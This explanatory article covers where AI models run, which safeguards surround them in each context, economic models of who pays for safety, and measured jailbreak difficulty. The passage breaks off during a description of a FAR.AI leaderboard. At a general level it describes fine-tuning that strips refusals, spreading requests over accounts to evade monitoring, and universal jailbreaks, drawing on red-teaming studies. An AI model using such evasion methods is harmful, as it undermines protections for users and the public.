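# Uneven safety investment across AI deployments: developer-run, third-party hosted and open-weight systems

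## Where AI models run and who controls the safeguards

Uneven safety investment means that more effort tends to go into protecting some copies of an AI model than others. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large file of numbers, called trained parameters or "weights", and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures that stop the model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Some safeguards are part of the file, so every copy includes them, but copying the file leaves behind any that were built into the computer systems around it. Protection therefore depends on the deployment context: who operates the model, who can access it and which safeguards surround it.

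GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in 2026, became available in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, because it worried about misuse. Z.ai then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own account. In the first stage Z.ai could choose each user, and in the second it could still monitor requests and close accounts. Once the weights were public, anybody could run the same model on a private machine, where Z.ai could do neither.

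Publishing a model's weights also increases the number of places where it runs. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that 23 of the 29 providers they examined on one listing service in the last quarter of 2025 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, a Chinese model with public weights. They argue that a model becomes a different service at each provider, and they list "safety wrappers" among the things that vary. They measured price, speed, capacity and reliability, but not the wrappers.

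### Roles and contexts

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The host is the organisation whose computers run the model for others. The deployer builds a product or service on the model and offers it to users. One company can hold more than one of these roles, and the companies behind the best-known chatbots hold all three.

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models open source, but Tse and colleagues point out that most of their developers withhold the training data and the training pipeline. The parameters of a closed-weight model stay with its developer or with hosts the developer has contracted. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. Users usually download open weights from a model hub, a site that distributes them. Some hubs also run models for users.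 Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) lists GitHub as a site that shares model components, Civitai as one that runs models for users, and Hugging Face as one that does both.

Six deployment contexts cover most of what happens to a model:

1. The developer's own app. The developer is also host and deployer, and controls everything between the user and the model.
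2. The developer's application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to the model and gets answers back.
3. A cloud company's catalogue, where a firm such as Amazon or Microsoft resells a closed-weight model under contract with its developer.
4. An independent host, which runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it.
5. A self-hosted copy, on a company's servers or a private person's computer.
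6. The developer's internal or test environment, where staff and automated agents use the model before any release or apart from it.

A model reached through an API may lack many of the guardrails in the developer's own app, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models from four companies, giving each a distressed speaker's account of an injury after a quarrel 30 times through the API and 30 times in the company's voice app. No API reply asked whether the speaker was safe, while the voice apps asked in 4 to 22 of 30 replies, depending on the company. But every API reply told the speaker to get medical care, and the voice apps did so in only 10 to 25 of 30. The study used a single scenario, and the companies ran different model versions in the API and the app, so some of the difference may come from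 the models themselves.

Developers have less reason to fear misuse in internal and test environments, because outsiders cannot access them. Testers also have a good reason to switch the safeguards off when they want to find out how much harm the model can do.

A third-party product can be built in any of these contexts except the internal one. A company that sells a homework tutor might call the developer's API, use the same model through a cloud company, rent an open-weight model from an independent host, run its own copy, or build the tutor as a custom assistant inside the developer's app. Pupils would see the same tutor in every case. The deployer can add its own filters, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports little or no published research on how widely or how well deployers do this.

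### The layers of safeguard

Developers can build in protection before training a model by filtering hazardous material out of its training data. Tse and colleagues rank this among the most durable defences for open-weight models, because nobody downstream can reactivate an ability that the model never acquired. However, a user can still supply the missing material through a search tool or an attached document, and filtering does not stop the model from using it.

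Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer does this too, and the result is also part of the weights, but it is much easier to undo. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) with a small number of harmful examples undid the safety training. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also unintentionally weaken refusals, and *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a paper on small models that people run on their own machines, adds that compressing a model may alter its safety behaviour.

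Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones, so whoever hosts the main model has to run them too. When OpenAI introduced its gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025, it described a two-step system for subjects such as biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers flag relevant content and a larger reasoning model reviews it. A developer can publish classifiers alongside its weights, but anyone who runs the weights can leave the classifiers off. Tse and colleagues think publishing them is worthwhile because they help against accidents and unskilled abusers.

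Attackers try to get past both refusals and classifiers with jailbreaks, which phrase or stage a request so that a harmful answer gets through. A universal jailbreak is a reusable attack that defeats a system's safeguards across most harmful requests of a given type. Testers care most about universal jailbreaks because, after a skilled person finds one, any number of unskilled people can copy it.

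The host monitors each account for patterns of abuse that a single request does not reveal, and suspends or bans accounts that show them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop, gives services that run models online the duty to monitor their use, but says that monitoring downloaded models "may be infeasible". An abuser can spread requests over many accounts to avoid detection, which Ansari (2026) lists in *Beyond Training* among the ways to attack safeguards at the point of use.

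Identity checks make that trick harder. The host asks who the customer is and may reserve the riskiest abilities for people it has vetted. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 cites "trusted access programs" of this kind. Ansari explains that the practice is hard to extend to everyone. Checks on those who rent computing power for training cover a few large, identifiable customers running long jobs, whereas a host that answers requests receives a great many small ones, many of them generated by software.

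The developer of a closed-weight model can patch its safeguards after release by changing the model or its classifiers for everyone, or it can withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a better version and hope that users switch to it. In the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledges that if attackers fine-tune them, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access. Data from Li and colleagues give reason to expect slow uptake of any fix, because customers kept using older versions, such as Qwen2.5-72B, well after newer ones had come out. They think it plausible that customers keep a version because it has already passed their own tests, though their snapshot cannot prove this.

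The table shows these layers for each of the six contexts. It builds on the roles that Partnership on AI and Tse et al. describe. The cloud company column is the least settled because private contracts determine much of what it covers.

| Layer | Developer's app | Developer's API | Cloud company's catalogue | Independent host | Self-hosted copy | Internal or test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
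| Training-data filtering | Developer runs it; users can supply missing material | Developer runs it; customers can supply missing material | As with the API | Developer ran it; host can retrain the model on missing material | Developer ran it; operator can retrain the model | Developer can keep an unfiltered version |
| Refusal training | Developer runs it; users can only try jailbreaks | Developer runs it; customers who can fine-tune may weaken it | As with the API | Developer ran it; host can weaken or remove it | Developer ran it; operator can weaken or remove it | Developer can use versions without it |
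| Classifiers | Developer runs or removes them | Developer runs or removes them | Developer or cloud company, by contract | Host decides whether to run any | Operator decides whether to run any | Developer can switch them off |
| Account monitoring and bans | Developer | Developer, with a narrow view of its customers' users | Cloud company; contract decides what the developer sees | Host decides | Nobody outside the operator | Developer, over its own staff and agents |
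| Identity checks | Developer | Developer, for the direct customer | Cloud company, by contract | Host decides | Nobody, unless the hub checks before download | Developer's own access rules |
| Patching | Developer, for all users | Developer, for all customers | Developer supplies the fix; contract decides who installs it | Host can install or ignore a new version | Operator can install or ignore a new version | Developer |

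Ansari's conclusion fits the table well. Fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can survive. He rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the point of use, and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production. That sounds reassuring until one reads the condition: the result holds only if the organisation serving the model cooperates and the user is no more than moderately capable. He treats copies on private hardware as a gap in coverage. (The ratings are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater checked seven of the twenty.)

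Developers are still expected to carry out most safety measures. Partnership on AI lists fifteen measures for open models, with the developer as a primary actor in twelve and the hosting service in five. Of the hosting service's five, only content moderation is meant to prevent harm; the other four concern detection and response. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has most of the duties, even though it has very few controls after release.

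### One-off and recurring costs

The developer pays for data filtering, refusal training and pre-release testing once per model, whether the model goes on to answer a million requests or a billion. The cost can still be large. Partnership on AI describes data filtering as demanding "significant resources and expertise" and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model, as resource-intensive. When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone downstream can use the results of this work without paying for it again.

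The cost of screening, by contrast, grows with every query. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had reached as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. That figure is self-reported, is the top of a range and may not apply to other firms, but it is large enough to matter to a business that competes on price. Human review of flagged accounts is also a recurring cost, as is losing customers who are blocked by mistake or who dislike having their requests stored and read. Partnership on AI sees a similar risk in licences that forbid harmful uses, which may push users towards less restricted models and so reduce investment in the safest ones.

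Patching falls somewhere in between, because its cost is irregular and hard to predict. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

A developer pays both the one-off and the recurring costs of safeguards in its own app and API, and it also collects the revenue. When a cloud company hosts the model, it and the developer split the recurring costs. An independent host gets the one-off work for free, but if it chooses to have screening and review, it must pay for them and absorb any lost business itself. The operator of a self-hosted copy also has to pay for any further safeguards, and an operator who intends harm will not pay for them. OpenAI does not serve its gpt-oss models through its API or ChatGPT, so someone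 else always runs them. The gpt-oss model card states that developers and enterprises will in some contexts need extra safeguards to match the "system-level protections" of OpenAI's own services.

The host's incentive to screen for misuse looks even weaker in Li and colleagues' model of customer choice. The customer picks the provider with the lowest weighted sum of delay, price and risk, less a credit for output speed. "Risk" covers timeouts, malformed or truncated output, billing problems and doubts about which model is really answering, but not misuse by others. A host that added screening would therefore become slower or more expensive and gain nothing in the formula. Listed prices for many models also cluster near the developer's official price, which leaves hosts little room to pass on the cost of screening. This is an inference from a model of choice, and some customers surely do want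 a screened service, though they would have to ask for it.

### Inferring investment

Published accounts seldom give enough detail to compare what organisations spend on safeguards per query. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), for instance, gives the company's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion, a total that does not separate the computing used to screen requests from the computing used to answer them. Safeguard spending is also hard to distinguish from other spending, because refusal training is part of making a usable product and an engineer who builds abuse detection may also work on payment fraud. Companies' descriptions of their own effort need careful reading too, because they are written for particular audiences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus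 as playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, presumably the opposite of what it would tell a regulator.

Safety investment therefore has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Staff numbers are one indicator, though job titles are loosely defined. Compute shares, such as OpenAI's 16%, are a more direct measure, but companies rarely publish them and use their own definitions when they do. Testing effort is easier to see. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation group METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models, but such a list doesn't show how long the testing took or what it cost.

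The remaining sign of safety investment is observed protection, meaning how much work it takes to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A gap that large suggests that someone did a lot of work on safeguards. It doesn't show how much money was spent, because a developer may spend little on an idea that works and a lot on one that fails. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, including well-defended ones.

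## Economic models of who pays for safety

Because organisations publish so little about their safety spending, some researchers specify what each organisation earns and pays, then calculate how much safety work it would do if it cared only about profit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents this as a game between the developer and the deployer of the same model. Each can make the model safer, and the two share the revenue from the finished product. The game contains no data about real companies, but it shows whether incentives favour more or less safety work, and under what assumptions.

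### Two companies sharing one revenue

The players move in a fixed order. A regulator first announces any minimum safety levels. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the model to a safety level s₀, and the deployer, seeing what it has received, raises the level to s₁. Safety here is a single number without a natural unit. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × s₁, where r is the price customers put on one unit of safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the one before. The payoffs are:

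- Developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²
- Deployer: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

The developer's share of the revenue is δ, a number between 0 and 1. The parameters c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for the developer and the deployer. Either company may reject the deal, and then both get nothing.

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last mover, here the deployer. One more unit of safety brings the deployer (1 − δ)r in revenue and costs it 2c₁(s₁ − s₀), so it adds safety until the two are equal, for a total increase of (1 − δ)r / 2c₁. That increase does not depend on s₀, so the deployer adds the same amount of safety to a safe model as to an unsafe one.

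The developer can work this out in advance. It knows that every unit it adds will raise the final level by exactly one unit, which earns it δr and costs it 2c₀s₀. It therefore stops at s₀ = δr / 2c₀, and the product ends up at

s₁ = δr / 2c₀ + (1 − δ)r / 2c₁.

With r, c₀ and c₁ all set to 1 and the revenue split equally, the developer supplies 0.25 and the deployer adds 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25² = 0.0625, leaving 0.1875.

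Both companies would earn more if both did more safety work. Each pays the full cost of its own work but collects only half of the revenue from it, so each leaves some worthwhile work undone and benefits from the other's work. A single company that owned both stages would add 0.5 at each, reach a level of 1 and earn 0.5 in total, compared with a combined 0.375 for the two separate companies.

A promise would not be enough to make the developer and deployer each invest 0.5. If the developer invested 0.5 and trusted the deployer to match it, the deployer would prefer to invest only 0.25, because it would then earn 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would earn 0.125, which is less than it earns by being cautious from the start. Laufer and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but cannot rely on each other to do it.

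### A floor that lowers safety

Now suppose a regulator requires deployers to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of developers. The market already delivers 0.5, but the rule still changes what happens when the developer cuts back. Without the rule, a developer that did less would end up with a less safe product and less revenue, whereas under the rule the deployer has to make up the difference.

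If the developer invests nothing, the deployer must pay for the full safety level of 0.49 itself. That costs 0.49² = 0.2401 out of revenue of 0.245, so the deployer stays in business with a profit of only 0.0049. The developer collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

That calculation holds the revenue split at one half. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues let the companies choose a new split that maximizes their combined payoff once the rule is in force. The developer then takes 351/400 of the revenue, nearly 88%, and supplies 0.245, almost as much as before. Final safety is still 0.49, and the deployer's payoff is zero. Safety therefore falls whether or not the companies renegotiate, but the developer's complete withdrawal depends on the split staying fixed.

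Safety can fall by much more than the 0.01 in the example. A calculation from the same formulas (not in the paper), with the equal split held fixed, shows that a deployer-only floor just above 0.375 would cut safety by about a quarter. The developer prefers to invest nothing under any deployer-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5. The lower threshold is 0.375 because half of that is 0.1875, the amount the developer would otherwise earn. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect. Above 0.5 the developer has to invest some itself again, since the deployer would otherwise make a loss and withdraw. With a floor of 0.5 or higher, safety cannot fall below the unregulated level.

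The same paper includes a proof that, whenever both companies in this kind of game get some of the revenue, there is a safety floor below the unregulated level that reduces safety if it applies only to the deployer. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share of the revenue is larger. In simulations of 49,686 games where companies invest in performance as well as safety, floors just below the unregulated level again backfired. When only the deployer faced a rule and the costs of safety and performance affected each other, the developer put its effort into performance and left the safety work to the deployer.

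### Floors that help both companies

The same game provides an argument for regulation. Suppose the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the deployer to reach 1. The developer would prefer to stop at 0.25 but must invest 0.5, at a cost of 0.25. The deployer would prefer to stop at 0.75 but must continue to 1, which also costs 0.25. Each receives half of the revenue of 1, so each payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and safety doubles.

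These are the levels that a single owner would have chosen. The rule works as a commitment device, binding each company to do what it would have liked to promise. Laufer and colleagues prove that floors of this sort, when set slightly above what each company already does, benefit both companies under any split that gives both some revenue. They suggest this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation. A company may have other motives, such as burdening a smaller rival, but the game doesn't include rivals.

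It matters who the floor applies to, even when it is high. Suppose the regulator imposed the floor of 1 on the deployer alone and the split stayed equal. The paper's formulas, again by our arithmetic, imply that the developer would supply about 0.29, just enough to keep the deployer from pulling out of the deal. Safety would still reach 1, but the developer would earn about 0.41 and the deployer nothing. A strong rule on deployers can therefore meet its safety target while moving almost all the cost onto the companies that build products.

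The problem can also vary by field. In one of the paper's examples, a single developer serves three deployers. A floor of 1.2 on the deployers alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and in total. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer removes the effect.

### Competing deployers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies one developer that sells access to several deployers who compete for customers. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data, or pay the developer for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

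The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each deployer separately. The deployers add safety training of their own and then decide how much to sell. Accidents cost the deployers money, through fines or lost reputation, but cost the developer nothing directly.

For each unit sold, a deployer's accident cost is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the amount of safety data the developer uses and k is the amount the deployer adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the developer's general data fits each deployer's task less well than the deployer's own. The number b sets how much poor training costs, and β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. This form follows the scaling laws that machine-learning researchers have found, in which errors fall predictably, and ever more slowly, as training data grows.

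Each example of safety data costs the deployer a constant amount λ. It keeps buying until one more example saves less than it costs, and the answer comes out as a target for the total:

k + n^ρ = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where A measures how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its own costs. If the developer has done part of the work, the deployer buys the rest. If the developer has already passed the target, the deployer buys nothing.

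The developer gains from safety only through fees. In each negotiation it captures a fraction φ of the deployer's gain from using the model, so φ measures its bargaining power. As long as the deployers are still topping up, more work by the developer saves each of them some data costs, and the developer gets back a part of that saving. Its investment (under a flat subscription fee) is then

n = (mφρλ / λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ)),

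where m is the number of deployers and λₚ is the developer's own cost per example. To maximise the profits of the whole industry, one would take the same formula and set φ to 1. If the developer has half the bargaining power and ρ is also one half, it invests 0.5² of the best amount for the industry, or a quarter. The deployers would together be willing to pay for more, but each bargains alone, after the developer has already spent its money. Fees charged per token (the small pieces of text for which AI companies bill) make the shortfall worse than subscriptions do.

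This underinvestment need not make the products less safe. As long as deployers add enough safety work to reach their own targets, they make up for whatever the developer leaves out, but the total cost is higher because each deployer has to repeat the work. The products end up less safe when the developer's work alone determines their safety and the developer does too little. This is more likely with many deployers, because one round of upstream training serves all of them, and because each deployer earns less profit and so has a lower safety target.

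Competition, by contrast, pushes deployers to spend more on safety. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from other deployers. Those sales are a gain for the deployer but only a transfer within the industry, so the industry's combined profit would be higher if every deployer spent less on safety. For example, under Tsoy's formulas, with five deployers, products that are halfway to being interchangeable and β equal to 1, the target is about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit. It is still about 3% below the level that is best when consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted.

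More competition does not always mean more safety. Tsoy compares deployers' safety with the level that would suit their industry, which is a low bar. Adding competitors also reduces each deployer's profits, which lowers its safety target.

### Why weak rules backfire in only one of the models

In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum safety requirement for deployers does no harm. If it is below the level they would choose anyway, nothing changes. If it is higher, they invest more, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A minimum requirement for the developer doesn't reduce total safety either, though a strict enough one could drive the developer out of the market.

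Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

The models differ in how the deployer reacts when the developer does less safety work. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the deployer adds a fixed amount of safety, so the product ends up less safe unless a legal minimum forces the deployer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the deployer aims for a fixed total level of safety and makes up the difference even when no law requires it. The developer therefore already has an incentive to leave work to the deployer, and a weak legal minimum does not increase it.

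The models also differ in who pays for the safety work that the developer leaves undone. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies share revenue, so the deployer bears its own safety costs. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate over what remains after the deployer has paid for its safety work, so a developer that shifts costs to the deployer gets a lower fee.

The second difference is enough to remove the backfiring by itself, as one can check by changing only that part of the first game. Keep the quadratic costs and all parameters at 1, but let the companies agree on a lump-sum fee after the developer has invested, dividing equally whatever revenue is left once the deployer has covered its safety costs. Without regulation the developer supplies 0.25, the deployer adds 0.5 and the developer earns 0.1875. Now impose a floor of 0.74 on the deployer, just under the resulting level of 0.75. A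 developer that invested nothing would leave the deployer with a bill of about 0.55 out of revenue of 0.74, and its own half of the remainder would be only 0.096. So it keeps investing 0.25. (Neither paper contains this variant.)

The model that fits better probably depends on the customer. A large company that negotiates its own contract can demand a discount if it must do a lot of safety work. A small company that pays the listed price per token usually can't, and the developer's income from it barely changes when that work becomes more expensive. The warning about weak rules therefore seems more relevant to small deployers, who are also least able to do safety work.

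### When the developer gives the weights away

Both models assume that the developer gets paid, but a developer that publishes its weights may get nothing from the people who use them. The first game can represent this case if the developer's share δ is set to zero and everything else is unchanged. Laufer and colleagues do not treat this case, so the arithmetic below is original, though it uses their formulas.

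The developer's investment falls from δr / 2c₀ to zero. The deployer now keeps all the revenue, so it raises its own investment to r / 2c₁. The product ends up less safe unless this increase makes up for the loss of the developer's investment. The table shows some cases with r and c₀ equal to 1.

| Number of deployers | Deployer's cost of safety work (c₁) | Final safety, developer gets half the revenue | Final safety, developer gets none |
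|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 (same as developer's) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 2 (twice the developer's) | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| One | 0.5 (half the developer's) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Three | 1 (same as developer's) | 1 for each | 0.5 for each |

If there is only one deployer, and safety work costs it the same as it would cost the developer, releasing the weights for free makes the deployer pay for all of that work but leaves the level of safety unchanged. Safety falls if the work costs the deployer more, and rises if it costs less. Either is possible in practice. A travel agency, for example, knows better than any developer what its customers ask. But only the developer can filter the original training data, and a small company building its own defences against misuse would start without the developer's staff or earlier test results.

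The last row matters most, because popular open-weight models have far more than three deployers. A paid developer collects from every deployer for the same safety work, so it does more of that work as the number of deployers grows. When it collects from none, each deployer has to do all the work itself. With N deployers, free weights lower safety whenever c₁ is greater than c₀ / N, so even deployers that do the work much more cheaply than the developer may not make up the loss. The formula overstates this effect because it assumes that customers pay as much for the hundredth unit of safety as for the first, but the direction of the effect seems robust.

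Tsoy leaves a full treatment of open weights to future work, but sketches the case in an appendix and gets a similar answer. If deployers could switch to an open-weight model but don't, the paid developer has to accept lower fees, and its safety investment stays the same. If they do switch, they have to reach their safety target on their own. Final safety is then generally lower than with a paid developer, because no developer is being paid for safety work that raises all the deployers above that target.

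### What an open-weight developer still earns

The developer of an open-weight model can still gain from releasing it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that chooses a degree of openness from 0 to 1. As the developer becomes more open, it gives up its share of the revenue in exchange for a reputational reward, ε. It also saves the cost of hosting, which passes to the users.

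If the developer in the zero-revenue example gains reputation in proportion to the safety of the final product, it invests εr / 2c₀ even without revenue, and the deployer still keeps everything it earns. With one deployer and equal costs, a reward of ε = 0.2 brings final safety to 0.6, compared with 0.5 under paid access. If safety work costs the deployer twice as much, the reward must reach 0.25 before free weights match the safety of paid access.

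In the model of Qiu and colleagues, the developer's reputational reward depends on how well the final model performs. Managing the safety risks of an open release appears only as a cost, which grows with performance and openness, so the developer has no reason in the formula to make the model safe. Reputation may work differently in practice, for instance if a scandal over misuse puts business customers off the developer's other products.

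Developers of open-weight models can also earn income from hosting. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, point out that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges deployers to run them on its own cloud service. This gives Alibaba some stake in the models' quality, but the stake is diluted because deployers can take the same weights to another host. In the case where deployers have double the safety costs, if hosting brought Alibaba a tenth of the revenue (a made-up figure), final safety would be 0.275, slightly above the 0.25 with no revenue.

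Wide adoption may also increase a developer's income later. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models, and their theory explains why a developer might want deployers to gain experience with its models. Experience with one family of models makes it cheaper for a deployer to stay with that family, so a developer may accept less income now to keep the customer. If learning is weak, however, the developer in their theory opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the deployer leave for a competitor. If learning is somewhat stronger, it keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make leaving harder. It charges a low fee only when learning is strong, and then it also opens the model up again, though not completely.

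Xu and colleagues' economic model covers the cost of adapting an AI model to a use, but it does not include safety. Deployers check how a model behaves as part of adapting it, however, so anything that discourages adaptation might also discourage safety work. Xu and colleagues find that a law requiring full openness can discourage adaptation in the short run, because it makes competitors' models so attractive that the developer stops trying to keep the deployer and raises its fee. Subsidies for deployers can also discourage adaptation, because the developer can raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

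Developers can also change how open they are. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. This fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction that developers become less open as their models improve, because a strong model can earn a lot without outside help. As long as this pattern holds, open models would tend to be the less capable ones, which limits the harm from their weak protection.

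### Harm to people outside the deal

In these models, all investment in safety happens because customers pay more for a safer product or because a deployer avoids the cost of an accident. But many of the safeguards described earlier protect other people. A bank that rents a chatbot gains little when the model refuses to help a stranger design a weapon, and the stranger's possible victims are not party to the contract. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the decision.

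Adding outsiders to the first game shows how large the gap can be (the figures are again original). Suppose each unit of safety is worth 1 to customers and also spares outsiders harm worth 1. The best level of safety for everyone combined is then 2, with the developer and the deployer contributing 1 each, but the unregulated market reaches only 0.5. The pair of floors that doubled safety and raised both companies' profits by a third reaches only 1, because those floors corrected the free-riding between the companies but didn't account for the harm to outsiders.

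The argument that companies should welcome regulation is also weaker here. Binding commitments made both companies richer because customers paid for the extra safety. If customers would not pay for a safeguard, r is zero, neither company invests in it, and any floor only adds to both companies' costs. Companies would then probably support rules on reliability and resist rules on misuse, unless they fear a disaster that would hurt them as well.

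The usual economic remedy for harm is to make someone pay for it. Tsoy examines legal liability for the developer in an appendix and finds that the amount of liability matters more than who bears it. If a regulator moves part of deployers' existing liability to the developer, safety investment stays the same, because the developer passes the cost on through higher fees. Adding new liability does increase investment, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the main effect is to make the whole business less profitable and leave less to invest. An open-weight developer charges no access fee, so it could not pass liability on this way. It would have to absorb the cost or stop publishing weights, so the question of legal liability, discussed later, matters more for open models than for closed ones.

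Tsoy's results also need care because their measure of market welfare adds up profits and consumers' gains from trade but leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to people. A separate calculation includes harm to consumers and finds, oddly, that the best level of safety investment can go down. Safer models are cheaper to use, so companies sell more, and if some accidents are unavoidable, more sales lead to more of them. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks and covers frequent, fairly small errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which decline smoothly as training data grows. Nobody can use that trend to estimate the chance that a model helps to start an epidemic, and a company that could not pay for the damage would have little reason to plan for the full cost.

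Public money could pay for safety work where private incentives are too weak. Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the developer's safety work might help where deployers fail to fund it jointly, and that taxes on the same companies could cover part of the cost. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes public and philanthropic funders as pivotal to research on safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are public. It also describes a commercial market for AI security tools, citing Protect AI, a start-up that the security company Palo Alto Networks was buying. Businesses are likely to spend on tools that protect their own systems, which leaves the protection of other people more dependent on public and philanthropic funding.

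Both safety models assume that the deployer can only add to the safety it receives, which fits open weights especially poorly. In the first game s₁ can never be lower than s₀, and in Tsoy's model k can never be negative. That is reasonable for a travel agency, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it gets no revenue from safety and may find the safeguards an obstacle, and fine-tuning can remove some of them cheaply. Against such a user, the developer's investment helps only to the extent that the safeguards survive attempts to remove them, which neither model accounts for.

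## Tests of how hard different systems are to misuse

Testers can measure how hard it is to get harmful help from an AI system by trying to get past its safeguards themselves. Three organisations have published comparisons. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts the hours its experts need, the American nonprofit FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) counts how many harmful requests a model answers.

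### Hours of expert time

The 40-fold difference in effort mentioned earlier comes from two tests of protection against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. An expert found a universal jailbreak for the older system in 10 minutes, because it still had a publicly known weakness. Finding one for the newer system took an expert more than 7 hours and required developing a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

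Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. Across all its tests, the institute found that universal jailbreaks produce forbidden information nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards. The newer safeguards therefore made a jailbreak harder to find but did little to limit what an attacker could get with it. The 40-fold figure also depends on one neglected weakness in the older system. If the developer had fixed that weakness, which may have taken little effort, the first test would have taken longer than 10 minutes and the increase would be smaller.

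Systems of about the same age can differ just as widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) said that one company's latest model took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's took about 5 hours. The type of request matters even more. A single model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Protection can have gaps even within one category, and the institute's testers got direct answers to some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

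Open-weight models, whose refusals are easy to remove, were quick to break. Attacks on them took about as long as attacks on closed-weight systems from less careful companies, or attacks involving the less protected types of request. A closed-weight model with weak safeguards may therefore take hardly any longer to break than an open-weight one, although its developer can still patch it and ban users.

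More capable models were not much harder to fool in a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. UK AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of attacks against that model. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies sees a slight positive trend in the data, but nothing close to a 40-fold change. Greater capability can also help the attacker, if the main model understands material that a weaker classifier does not.

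Outsiders can't easily check these results. The institute doesn't name the companies, illustrates each kind of difference with only a couple of tests, and sometimes tests a version whose safeguards differ from those on the public version. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The time an attack takes depends on who the attackers are and what they already know. The testers also keep improving, so a rise in hours may understate how much the defences have improved.

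In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, the number of hours an expert needs to break a system will probably become a less useful measure of how hard it is to misuse, because attackers can pay for computing instead of an expert's time.

### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI technical report (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), compared the flagship models of four companies in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. All four are closed-weight, and FAR.AI accessed them through their developers' APIs.

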